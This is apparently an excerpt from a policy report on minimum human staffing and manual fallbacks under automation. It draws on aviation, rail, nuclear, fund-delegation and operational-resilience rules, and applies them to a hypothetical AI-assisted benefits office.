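For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let qualified pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the aircraft normally needed two pilots. It withdrew the exemption in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

*FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions for flying alone. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) adds that there had been fatal accidents. These don't by themselves show that a second pilot would have helped, since fatal accidents also happen with two pilots. The noncompliance matters more for setting a minimum crew, because anyone can see whether a cockpit has two people,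 but an inspector must examine records to learn whether a lone pilot has met every condition. A regulator that replaces a required headcount with conditions should therefore expect to spend more on inspection.

### Two people on a freight train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor is in charge of the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national rail safety regulator, made two people the default minimum. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), in which the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule, describes several ways to run a train with fewer than two.

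| Operation | Condition for using one person |
|---|---|
| Small or regional railroad that had done so for at least two years | Notify the FRA and adopt safety rules, even if the train carries hazardous materials |
| Small or regional railroad starting to do so, without hazardous materials | The same |
| One of the largest railroads, or any railroad starting to carry hazardous materials this way | Get FRA approval by showing that the operation is "as safe or safer" than with two people |
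| Some tourist and passenger trains, remote-controlled trains and unloading operations | None, because the rule doesn't apply |

The safety rules require an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and eventually stops the train if the engineer doesn't respond. A railroad that needs approval must submit a detailed risk assessment, which the FRA opens to public comment for 60 days. If the FRA grants approval, the railroad must report safety data every year.

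The FRA justified the rule mainly by pointing to what a second crew member can do. A conductor can set hand brakes, or separate a stopped train so that an ambulance can get through a crossing. One former engineer described a child on the track who did not react to the horn and bell until the conductor ran onto the front of the engine and gave a visual warning. An automatic system now prevents many collisions and derailments, but the FRA identified eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system doesn't perform. The agency also cited freight trains nearly three miles long and the rate of accidents caused by human factors, which rose by over 40% between 2013 and 2022.

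This evidence shows that a second crew member is useful in some emergencies, but not how often those emergencies happen or that trains with one-person crews have more accidents.

### What accident data can show about crew size

The FRA acknowledged in 2016 that it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones, and it dropped an earlier version of the rule in 2019 for that reason. The two accidents that had prompted the proposal don't settle the question either. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. Later that year, a train collided with derailed grain cars in Casselton, North Dakota. The two trains had crews of two and three, and crew members helped to contain the fire. This suggests that extra people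 can help after an accident, although they did not prevent this one.

Ordinary accident records are little better. The largest railroads use at least two people on all their main lines, so experience with one-person crews comes mostly from smaller railroads, whose trains tend to be shorter and slower. A lower accident rate on those lines might have nothing to do with crew size. The FRA's accident form recorded how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab. In 2016, federal accident investigators asked the FRA to collect that number too.

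Even with perfect records, researchers would need a long time to learn whether one-person trains are less safe than two-person trains. Suppose two-person trains have one serious accident per million miles, and one-person trains on the same lines have 25% more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 110 million miles of one-person operation. (This assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level and a precisely known rate for two-person trains.) At 2 million such miles a year, that would take 55 years. A clean record over a few million miles is therefore weak evidence that one person is enough.

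Railroads and their trade associations challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that the FRA could rely on research, testimony and reasonable predictions, because waiting for statistical certainty would mean waiting for crashes. The court reviewed whether the agency had acted within its powers and explained itself adequately, which is a lower standard than proving that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews.

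Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, noting that the FRA had relied on largely the same six research reports it found insufficient in 2019 and had not linked the rise in human-factor accidents to crew size. The study it cited on longer trains used data from 2008 to 2017, so it could not show what had changed since 2019. These points seriously weaken the FRA's argument that new evidence supported the rule, but they don't show that one person is enough. The rule stayed in force after the ruling.

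### How a metro runs without a crew

Some metros carry passengers with no staff on board. The American crew rule doesn't cover metros separate from the national rail network. The international safety standard for driverless metros, IEC 62267, starts from the functions of running a train, such as controlling its speed, keeping people off the track, supervising the doors and handling emergencies. The operator then has to assign each function to equipment or to staff off the train. French law requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones.

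Paris converted Line 1 of its Metro, which had run with drivers since 1900, to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012. It installed platform doors that keep people off the track, which partly replaces the driver's lookout. Control room staff deal with trains that stop in tunnels. Freight trains cross public roads and run for hundreds of miles on open track, so the safety of driverless metros is poor evidence that freight trains would be safe without drivers, until something else watches the track and deals with stopped trains there.

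### The nuclear staffing table

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted a fixed staffing table in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The table, in regulation 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets the following minimum staffing per shift for reactors that are all running and share one control room.

| Reactors | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
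| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The last row comes from a footnote, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) interprets as suggesting those numbers. The regulation also requires a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor. NRC's *Issue 175* points out that the table covers only licensed operators. It sets no minimum for other workers needed in an emergency, such as firefighters, though separate requirements cover some of these workers.

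A fixed table suits plants that resemble each other. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which up to 12 small reactors share one control room. Under the existing rule, the plant could have needed 12 people at the controls. In 2015 the company proposed six licensed operators for the whole plant, and later reduced the number to three.

### Deriving a number from the work

NuScale had to show that its crew could do everything the plant might require. The method combines tests of the proposed crew with the NRC's general approach to control-room design, outlined in the agency's *Human Factors Engineering*.

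1. **List the functions.** Engineers write down everything that has to happen to keep the plant safe, such as shutting down a reactor and removing its heat.
2. **Assign each function.** They decide whether a person, an automatic system or the physical design will perform it. In the accidents that NuScale's design must withstand, no operator has to intervene for 72 hours.
3. **Analyse the human tasks.** For each task left to people, they record what information and controls it needs, how long it takes and how much attention it demands.
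4. **Propose a crew.** NuScale proposed two senior operators and one operator, and gave each a defined role.
5. **Find the worst combinations.** The scenarios included trouble in several modules at once, accidents beyond those the plant is designed for, and the loss of many control-room displays.
6. **Set the pass marks.** Crews had to finish tasks within set times. Observers also measured their workload, using a scale developed by NASA, and their awareness of what the plant was doing.
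7. **Test real crews.** Two trained crews worked through three scenarios in a realistic simulator. The NRC checked that they had not seen the results of earlier rehearsals.
8. **Tie the number to the design.** A future plant operator must show that the finished control room keeps the features on which the test relied.

NuScale had already tested six-person crews this way. Nuclear Engineering International describes two weeks of trials in August 2016, with NRC auditors present for one of the weeks. The smaller crews also met every criterion, and the NRC accepted the three-person plan in May 2021, according to correspondence published by NuScale Power (2021). Any company that wants to use the plan must still request an exemption from the ordinary staffing rules.

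The trials show that three people can handle the hardest situations the trial designers thought of, but they are much weaker evidence of how reliably every crew would do so. Two crews each ran three scenarios, and six runs are too few to rule out frequent failures. The stronger reason to accept a small crew is that operators have time to correct a mistake, because they can easily shut down a module and the design then cools it without their help. The method also establishes that three people are enough but doesn't show that two would be too few.

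The advisory committee supported the plan but called it a major departure that could set a strong precedent. It recommended adding an independent engineering expert to the crew during the first start-up, until people had experience running several modules. It also warned that operators might become overconfident in the computer displays, and wanted drills to cover partial, confusing display failures as well as complete ones. No NuScale plant was operating by late 2026, so the proposed crew size had not been tested in a working plant.

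### From a fixed number to an approved plan

Part 53, a newer, alternative set of NRC rules that reactor companies can use, applies this approach generally. According to NRC guidance, the applicant proposes the minimum number of operators, which the NRC no longer prescribes. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires applicants to describe which safety functions people, automation and physical design will perform.

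If a plant depends on people to control an accident, the applicant must support its staffing numbers with an analysis of how people will do the work. If the design can control an accident without them, the applicant must still provide enough operators to monitor the reactors continually, and someone must always be responsible for the plant. Both kinds of plant need engineering expertise available to the shift. Staffing plans must also cover maintenance, firefighting and security, which the 1983 table left out.

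The NRC must approve each applicant's staffing plan, and the operating company must then keep to it. The required number depends on the plant, but an inspector can still check it by counting the crew. The NRC must also judge the analysis behind each plan, which takes more expertise than reading a number from a table.

### Do crew rules protect jobs?

Crew rules have sometimes protected jobs that no longer served a purpose. When diesel engines replaced steam, American rail unions fought for decades to keep firemen on locomotives, although diesels had no fire to tend. In 1963 an arbitration board let railroads eliminate about 90% of those jobs in freight and yard service. The pilots' union was also wrong to insist on a third crew member in the 1980s.

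Critics see the 2024 rail rule the same way. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that the FRA issued it "under the guise of safety" after Congress declined to legislate a minimum. In Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*, the president of the largest rail union calls the rule "historic" for his members and says it shows respect for their work. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported the rule, which suggests an organised campaign more strongly than it suggests that one-person crews are dangerous.

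The FRA's treatment of wages is also suspect. It estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, but left out the pay of crew members whom railroads would not otherwise have used. The FRA reasoned that a railroad could avoid this cost by getting approval for one-person operation. That assumes railroads could realistically get approval, and they argued that almost nobody could meet the "as safe or safer" standard.

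Unions endorse minimum crew rules, but there is stronger evidence that the rules aren't only meant to save jobs. The exemptions in the rail rule let small railroads run many trains with one person, and the final version dropped a planned ban on one-person crews carrying hazardous materials. Neither makes sense if the only aim was to save jobs. According to the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the Trump administration defended the rule, which its predecessor had issued, although both parties may have wanted rail workers' votes. In aviation, unions campaign for two pilots, but EASA's researchers reached their own conclusion and Airbus accepted it. Railroads have a financial interest too, since they save a salary for every crew member they remove.

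A rule can protect both jobs and safety, so its supporters' motives don't determine whether it is justified. It is more useful to ask whether the rule lets an employer remove a person once something else reliably does that person's safety work. NuScale met that condition. The American rail rule formally allows such removals, and the FRA's decisions on the first serious applications will show whether it allows them in practice.

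### Who has to prove what

When accident data are thin, the burden of proof often decides the outcome.

| Decision | Who had to make the case | What they had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Letting one pilot fly an airliner's cruise | Supporters of the change | Safety at least equal to two pilots |
| Creating the rail floor | The FRA | A reasonable explanation, without proof from accident data |
| Running a large railroad's train with one person | The railroad | Safety equal to or better than with two people |
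| Letting three people run 12 reactors | NuScale | Ability to do the hardest work in time, and a design that tolerates delay |

The rail dispute shows how much this choice matters. In 2019 the FRA declined to require two-person crews, citing a lack of data, and tried to stop states from requiring them. A different appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because it found that the lack of data could not justify what amounted to a national one-person rule. The 2024 rule required most railroads that wanted to use fewer than two people to show that doing so was safe.

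Once people are used to a smaller minimum crew, the burden of proof can shift back to the regulator. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that after the FAA withdrew its single-pilot exemption for Citation jets, groups representing their operators asked it to release the data behind the decision. The request is reasonable, but after 40 years a regulator may find it hard to separate the effect of flying alone from differences in pilots, routes and aircraft. A regulator that lowers a crew minimum should start collecting comparable data on the first day and set an end date for the permission.

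The regulator should also choose a standard that an applicant can meet or fail within a reasonable time. An institution may need decades to prove that a smaller crew causes no more rare disasters than a larger one, but it can show within a few weeks whether the smaller crew can do a defined set of tasks, provided that the regulator chooses the tasks and mistakes are recoverable.

### A floor for the benefits office

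The benefits office can base its own minimum staffing on the work its people must be able to do. Suppose, as before, that a caseworker decides 1,000 claims a year and the AI handles 95% of 100,000 claims. The office considers three situations.

| Situation | Work for people | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 5,000 difficult claims and 3,000 random rechecks | 8 |
| The AI stops working for a month | Urgent claims, assumed to be a fifth of the total | 20 |
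| A court finds a faulty rule | 30,000 old claims within two years, plus 5,000 difficult claims and 5,000 new claims a year that the AI can't be trusted with | 25 |

The floor is 25, because the same people can cover every situation as long as no two happen at once. If the court allowed four years, the third situation would need 18 people, and the floor would drop to the 20 needed for the outage. The office could lower the floor further by making it safe to wait, much as NuScale did with its cooling. For example, it might automatically pay a provisional amount during an outage and correct it later. That wouldn't help someone whose provisional payment was zero, so people would still have to handle those claims first.

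The office should test the 25 employees on a week of the hardest mix, about 500 claims, because they may decide fewer than it calculated. The test should measure both speed and accuracy. It should include claims that look routine but aren't, and the staff shouldn't know beforehand which claims they will get.

In an ordinary year there is full-time work for only eight of the 25 caseworkers. Shared equally, that work gives each of them 320 claims a year, about a third of a normal load. Their skills may fade without practice, as pilots' do, so the floor should specify a minimum number of claims that each person decides unaided, as well as a headcount. The office could meet that minimum by giving caseworkers some of the claims the AI would otherwise decide. The floor should also rise with the caseload, perhaps to 25 caseworkers for every 100,000 claims, or it will become too small.

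If 25 caseworkers handle separate claims, they don't check each other's work as pilots on the same flight do. For decisions that could leave a family without money, the office may need two people on each case as well as a minimum staff of 25. If managers later want to cut the staff to 15, they should have to run the office with 15 people during its hardest week before anyone leaves.

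## Limiting dependence on outside providers: financial regulation

Keeping at least 25 caseworkers helps the benefits office if its AI fails, but the office also depends on the company that sells it the AI. That company could go bankrupt, triple its prices or change the system without asking. Financial regulators have dealt with this kind of dependence for years, because banks and fund managers pay other companies to do much of their work. One of their rules resembles a delegation cap, although it limits delegation to other firms rather than to machines.

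### The letter-box rule

Hedge funds, private equity funds and most other funds outside the EU's rules for ordinary retail funds count as alternative investment funds. EU law lets their managers hire another company to choose investments, but bars them from delegating so much that they become "letter-box entities", companies that manage funds in name only.

Article 82 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 231/2013* (2012) sets four tests, and a fund manager that fails any one of them is no longer considered the fund's manager. The right-hand column applies them to the benefits office.

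| A manager is a letter-box entity if it | At the benefits office |
|---|---|
| No longer has the expertise and resources to supervise the delegated work and manage its risks | Nobody on the staff can tell whether a decision on part-time earnings is wrong |
| No longer has the power to take key senior management decisions, such as how to carry out the investment strategy | The supplier chooses which claims the AI decides alone |
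| Loses its contractual rights to inspect the delegate and give it instructions, or can't use them in practice | The office can't examine the AI's decisions or have a rule corrected |
| Delegates investment management "to an extent that exceeds by a substantial margin" what it does itself | The AI decides far more claims than the caseworkers do |

A company that fails a test no longer counts as the fund's manager. Britain kept the same tests after leaving the EU. *FUND 3.10 Delegation*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also requires managers to be able to withdraw a delegation "with immediate effect" when that is in investors' interests.

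Only the fourth test is a cap, while the other three protect oversight capacity directly. The benefits office would have failed the first test no matter what share of claims its AI decided.

### Judging the margin without a percentage

The regulation doesn't quantify a "substantial margin". Supervisors must consider the value of the assets that delegates manage, along with seven other criteria. These include the fund's risk profile, how important the delegated assets are to the fund's goals, which tasks the manager has kept, and whether the delegate belongs to the same corporate group.

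Suppose the manager of a €100 million fund delegates €80 million, held in shares of large companies, to another firm and keeps €20 million in complex derivatives. By value, the manager has delegated 80% of the fund. But if the derivatives produce most of the fund's risk, a supervisor could reasonably decide that the manager still does much of the important work. If the two firms swapped portfolios, the manager would manage 80% of the assets but might have delegated the most important decisions.

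The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, narrowed this judgment in an opinion on firms moving from Britain after Brexit. ESMA (2017) told supervisors to assess each fund separately, so a manager that runs five funds itself and delegates five others entirely can't claim to delegate 50% on average. Supervisors should also examine more closely any relocating firm with fewer than three full-time-equivalent local staff managing investments, managing risk or monitoring delegates, though such a firm can still get permission.

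Under the same opinion, a manager that follows an adviser's recommendation without first doing its own qualified analysis has delegated the decision. Checking only that the investment breaks none of the fund's restrictions isn't enough, and the manager must keep a record of its analysis. By this standard, the benefits office would have to count a draft decision as delegated if the caseworker only checked that the form was complete. That is a better definition than one based on how often people agree with the AI, although an inspector still has to find out whether the recorded analysis took place.

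Firms that delegate to save money must show that they would still save after paying to vet and monitor the delegate. An institution buying AI could do the same calculation, which would stop it from counting every caseworker's salary as a saving and then finding that it can't afford people to review the AI's work.

The cap is looser than it sounds, because a manager can apparently hand over every investment choice if it keeps enough of the risk management. Investment management consists of portfolio management (choosing the investments) and risk management, and the law firm Katten quotes the European Commission's explanation that a manager has to perform "at least functions relating to either risk or portfolio management". The equivalent at the benefits office would be letting AI decide every claim while people monitored its error rate. Those people might notice the fault in the part-time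 earnings rule, but they would have no practice deciding 30,000 claims by hand.

In 2020 ESMA suggested that the Commission tighten the rules by adding clear quantitative criteria or listing core functions that managers could never delegate, according to Arthur Cox's *ESMA Recommends Legislative Review* (2020). The industry had resisted tighter control in 2018, when ICMA, a trade association, argued that giving ESMA a say over individual delegation arrangements could endanger a successful way of running funds. A rigid ceiling on delegation could hurt investors, since a small manager in Dublin may serve them better by hiring a specialist in Japanese shares than by choosing the shares itself.

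### What the 2024 amendments added

When legislators amended the law in 2024, they asked for more information but set no percentage. EU countries had until 16 April 2026 to put the changes into national law. Not all did so on time, and Estonia appears in the European Commission's list of infringement cases, *MAY2026-NON-COM CYCLE* (2026).

Arthur Cox (2025) explains that the amendments keep the basic delegation model but extend it to more services. A company applying to become a manager must now describe the people and technology it uses to manage portfolios and risk and to monitor delegates. For each new fund, it must say whether it delegates these functions fully or partially. From 16 April 2027, managers must also regularly report how many full-time-equivalent staff do this work and give details about their delegates.

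The amended directive also requires at least two EU residents to run each fund management company full-time. Managers must report what percentage of each fund's assets their delegates manage and how many staff monitor those delegates. Supervisors will soon have the percentages needed to apply a numerical cap, but the law doesn't set one. Collecting the figures first is sensible because a limit chosen without knowing the normal range could disrupt much of the industry or have no effect. Legislators considering a cap on delegation to AI could also start by requiring companies to report how much they delegate.

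### How often supervisors enforce the rule

National supervisors imposed 209 sanctions and other measures under the directive in 2024, and 1,399 between 2013 and 2024, according to ESMA's *Annual Sanctions Report 2025* (2025). The most common reason in 2024, accounting for 50 of them, was a failure to have or use adequate resources and procedures. The report lists only the most frequently used articles separately, and the letter-box ban isn't one of them. The remaining category may include a few cases, but the ban is clearly not a major source of penalties. It may do more good earlier, when a supervisor tells an applicant to hire more people before it can open.

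Enforcement also varies widely between countries. Ireland has the fourth-largest market for these funds in the European Economic Area, but it imposed its first sanctions under the directive only in 2024, though it had already punished fund companies under its own national rules. The Netherlands, which has a fairly large market, imposed none that year.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2024) shows how a delegation can go wrong even when the fund manager keeps all its formal rights. Waystone Fund Management hired an investment manager for a new fund that would buy assets that are hard to sell and value. Waystone relied partly on checks from 2015, when the investment manager was trading in liquid markets. The investment manager put 89% of the fund into two loan notes issued by a company that one of its senior executives owned. That company also supplied the only valuations.

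Waystone was supposed to get regular reports from the investment manager, but it received none for more than two years and did nothing about it. It did receive monthly questionnaires, in which the manager answered "N/A" to the question about conflicts of interest. Investors lost €10.2 million. Waystone admitted the breaches and agreed to a fine of €393,512, about 4% of that loss.

The central bank punished Waystone for failing to supervise its delegate, not for being a letter-box entity. Luxembourg's supervisor similarly fined UBS Asset Management (Europe) after examining its internal governance (CSSF, 2024). That case involved funds whose delegated portfolio manager had invested in notes from Greensill, a finance company that later collapsed. It is much easier for a supervisor to prove that nobody followed up on a missing report than to prove that a margin was "substantial".

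The supervisors' own work has been uneven. ESMA's *Brexit peer review report* (December 2022) examined how France, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had authorised fund managers moving from Britain. None of the four met expectations on delegation, because none had thoroughly checked why firms delegated and how they had vetted their delegates. Some countries used size thresholds up to 20 times as high as others when deciding how much to demand of a firm.

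Ireland's central bank replied that the findings did not represent its standards, and The Irish Times' *Central Bank rejects negative European watchdog findings on Brexit-related approvals* (2022) points out that the sample was small. Luxembourg's supervisor also disagreed, according to Investment Officer's *Luxembourg fund managers ordered to review costs and fees*. Still, a 20-fold difference is hard to explain by sampling. An AI cap with an undefined margin would probably produce similar differences between countries, and companies could then choose the most lenient country.

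### Planning for a provider to fail

Most financial rules on outside providers require a firm to keep its services going when a provider fails, rather than limit how much it delegates. The firm first identifies the services that customers or markets can't do without. It then works out which people, systems and suppliers each service needs, decides how much disruption would be tolerable, and tests whether it could stay within that limit. It also plans how to leave each important supplier.

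| | EU | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), from January 2025 | Operational resilience rules from March 2022, with full compliance by March 2025 | Prudential standard CPS 230, from July 2025 |
| What firms identify | Critical or important functions | Important business services | Critical operations |
| What firms set | Targets for recovery time and data loss | A maximum tolerable disruption, including a time limit | Limits on time and data loss, and a minimum level of service during disruption |
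| Testing | At least once a year | Severe but plausible scenarios | A yearly exercise, using severe but plausible scenarios |
| Leaving a supplier | Documented and "sufficiently tested" exit plans | Separate plans for an orderly exit and an emergency one | A policy for replacing and leaving important suppliers |

At the benefits office, the most important service is paying people who would otherwise have no money. Suppose managers set a limit of five working days for deciding these urgent claims, which are a fifth of the total. If the AI stopped and the office had no caseworkers, it would break that limit after five days. With the five caseworkers it has left, the office could decide urgent claims at only a quarter of the rate they arrived, and would break the limit after just under seven days. With 20, it could stay within the limit indefinitely.

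Australia's requirement to set a minimum level of service is the most useful of these requirements for AI, because a firm must state what it would still deliver without its usual system. If that system is an AI and the backup is people, the firm has to work out how many people it needs.

All three sets of rules mainly address service outages. An AI that misapplies a rule can still answer every claim on time and stay within every limit on downtime. The benefits office could have passed a test based on these limits every year until the court ruled against it. A resilience rule for AI decisions should therefore also limit how many wrong decisions an institution may make before it notices the errors and stops.

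### A risk no single firm can see

Suppose ten lenders each rely on an AI supplier whose system is down one day in 1,000. If they use ten different suppliers that fail independently, five or more lenders will be down on the same day about once in four trillion days. If they all use the same supplier, all ten will be down together about once every three years. Each lender sees the same outage rate in both cases, so none of them can detect the danger by studying its own supplier.

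A lender may not know that it shares a supplier with other lenders. Two lenders could buy software from different companies that both rent the same AI model, or that run different models in the same data centre. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and report it to their supervisors, who can combine the registers to see which companies many firms depend on.

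European authorities used this information to designate their first 19 critical technology providers in November 2025. PwC Legal's *EU supervisors 2025 annual reports* (2026) treats the start of oversight of these providers as the year's main development in the authorities' joint work.

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
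| Technology services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Data centres and telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list, although banks can reach their models through some of the cloud companies that were. European authorities can demand information from a designated provider, inspect it and recommend changes. They can impose daily penalties if it doesn't cooperate with their investigations. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms stop using the provider. But designation doesn't limit how many banks may depend on Amazon, or for how much of their work, and it doesn't restrict growth as the Wells Fargo asset cap did.

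Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but the Treasury has to designate a company before regulators can use them. By January 2026 it had designated none. That month, a parliamentary committee criticised the delay and called for the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

Central banks have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI models. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that financial firms named. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that dependence on a few AI providers could threaten the whole financial system if firms couldn't switch quickly. It also worried that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk at once. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors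 the financial system, raised similar concerns in October 2025 and reported that authorities were still at an early stage of tracking how firms use AI.

Spreading firms across several models would reduce the risk of simultaneous outages more than the risk of shared mistakes. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may make the same mistakes. A regulator could limit the share of a sector that uses any one model, but some firms would then have to use a worse one, and their customers would be worse off.

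### When every rival is also an AI

Financial regulators usually accept that a firm can deal with a failed provider by finding another. The letter-box regulation lets a manager protect continuity by moving the work to another third party or doing the work itself. Under DORA, firms similarly plan to transfer a service to a new supplier or bring it in-house. Switching suppliers makes sense when they are fund managers, because a rival fund manager employs people who know how to choose investments. If the supplier is an AI company, its rivals are probably AI companies too, so switching would leave the firm dependent on AI.

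| What goes wrong at the benefits office | Does another AI solve it? | What caseworkers are needed for |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier goes bankrupt | Yes, after a switch | Covering the gap and testing the replacement |
| The supplier triples its price | Yes, after a switch | Testing the replacement |
| The AI misapplies a rule | Only if the other AI applies it correctly | Working out which answer is right |
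| Every available AI makes the same mistake | No | Deciding the affected claims |
| A court orders people to decide old claims again | No | Deciding all of them |

Bringing the service in-house doesn't necessarily help either. The office could run a freely available model on its own computers and no longer depend on the supplier, but this wouldn't give caseworkers any practice at deciding claims.

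Even switching to a rival AI takes skilled people. To test the new system as thoroughly as the first, caseworkers would have to decide another 3,000 claims by hand, which would take five full-time caseworkers about seven months, or 25 about six weeks. Reusing old claims that people had decided correctly could save time, provided the law hadn't changed since. An institution that has lost its expertise may therefore be unable to switch suppliers safely, even if it has many to choose from.

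The letter-box rule also has a gap for purchased software. According to ESMA's 2017 opinion, buying standard software "off-the-shelf" is a supporting task that falls outside the delegation rules. A fund manager that let bought software choose every investment might therefore have delegated nothing in the legal sense. The manager would still owe its investors proper care, and DORA would probably cover the software supplier, but the fourth test would compare the manager's work only with that of other firms, without counting the work done by the software.

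A legislator adapting the rule for AI would have to count software as a delegate and require one plan for leaving the supplier and another for returning the work to people. Not every function needs both plans. A bank that blocks card fraud in real time can only plan to switch to another automated system, perhaps a simpler one. For contested benefit claims, the plan for returning the work to people matters more.

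### Whether exit plans get used

Firms seldom carry out a full exit from an important supplier because it is expensive and risky. Regulators want firms to test their exit plans, but managers could meet DORA's requirement that plans be "sufficiently tested" by talking through the plan in a meeting. Supervisors don't routinely publish test results, so outsiders can't tell how many plans would work.

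The British bank TSB shows how hard even a planned exit can be. In April 2018, after more than two years of preparation, it moved its customers from computer systems run by Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform run by a company in its new owner's group. The data transferred successfully, but the platform malfunctioned. The problems affected all of TSB's branches and many of its 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million. Successful moves get much less attention, so this case doesn't show how often exits fail. But TSB chose the date and had a replacement ready, and a firm whose supplier suddenly collapsed would have neither advantage.

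Waystone's contract put its delegate under its supervision and control, but the company still tolerated the missing reports for two years. It tried to get the money back only after an auditor had raised concerns, and by then it could recover less than half. An exit plan therefore needs to specify what triggers it, such as two missed reports, as well as where the work will move.

The benefits office could keep both of its fallbacks, its own caseworkers and a second AI supplier, in use at a modest cost. If the caseworkers recheck a random sample of claims each year, the office could send the same claims to the second supplier. The comparison would show whether the office's data still worked in another system and whether the two AIs made the same mistakes. It would not show whether the office could move all 100,000 claims at once.

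## Keeping a manual fallback that works in an outage

A manual fallback is the people, tools and procedures that keep a service going when its automation fails. An institution can have one on paper for years without knowing whether it works, then find out within an hour of an outage. Outages are good evidence about reversibility because they are unplanned and staff have to deal with real cases. Most of the outages below did not involve AI, but in each one people had to manage without computers that normally did much of the work.

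| Outage | What continued | How long the disruption lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | Crews restored power to about 225,000 customers by hand | Several hours without power, and restricted operation for much longer |
| Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | About 50% of production in the worst-hit division, and close to normal elsewhere | The worst-hit division mostly reached 70–80% within a week |
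| UK flight planning, August 2023 | About 7.5% of normal flight-plan processing | Seven hours of flight restrictions, then days of delays |
| American hospitals, 2016–2021 | 76–83% of normal patient volume | Up to three weeks |
| Brussels Airport, September 2025 | About 85% of departures | A bad weekend and a further week of cancellations |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | Unknown | Up to three and a half hours |

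These percentages show that "we can go back to manual" may mean almost normal service or almost none. They can't be used to rank the organisations, because they measure different things.

### Ukraine's power grid and Norsk Hydro

On 23 December 2015, attackers got into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened the breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, an American industrial cybersecurity programme. Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. At one distributor, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

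The crews could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. But Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* notes that operators remained constrained for a substantial period after power was restored.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, suffered a cyberattack on 19 March 2019. Hydro said most of its divisions kept production close to normal by using labour-intensive manual procedures. The exception was Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the division was running at 50% of capacity that week. Most of its units had reached 70–80% by 26 March, according to BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*. News reports described retired workers coming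 back to help run machines the old way, which fits the argument for keeping experienced people but is only an anecdote.

Hydro also had a problem that skill at the furnace couldn't solve. A rival manufacturer told the trade news service Argus that Hydro could make metal but couldn't ship it, because it had lost access to customers' order numbers and addresses. A competitor isn't the most reliable source, but the weakness is common. Caseworkers at the benefits office could know every rule and still be unable to pay anyone if the claimants' bank details were in the failed system.

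### The UK's flight-planning failure

NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, lost its automatic flight-plan processing on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route included two places with the code DVL, Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software confused the two, calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down. The backup system ran the same software on the same flight plan, so it shut down too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

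Staff could still type in flight plans, but they could manage only about 60 an hour, compared with a typical 800. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans the software rejected. A second centre, at Prestwick, had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a full plan.

NATS used this small capacity mainly to keep information about airborne flights accurate, and restricted how many other flights could take off. It allowed 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and only 30 from 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, so the fallback served its most important purpose, but it did not prevent disruption to more than 700,000 people's journeys.

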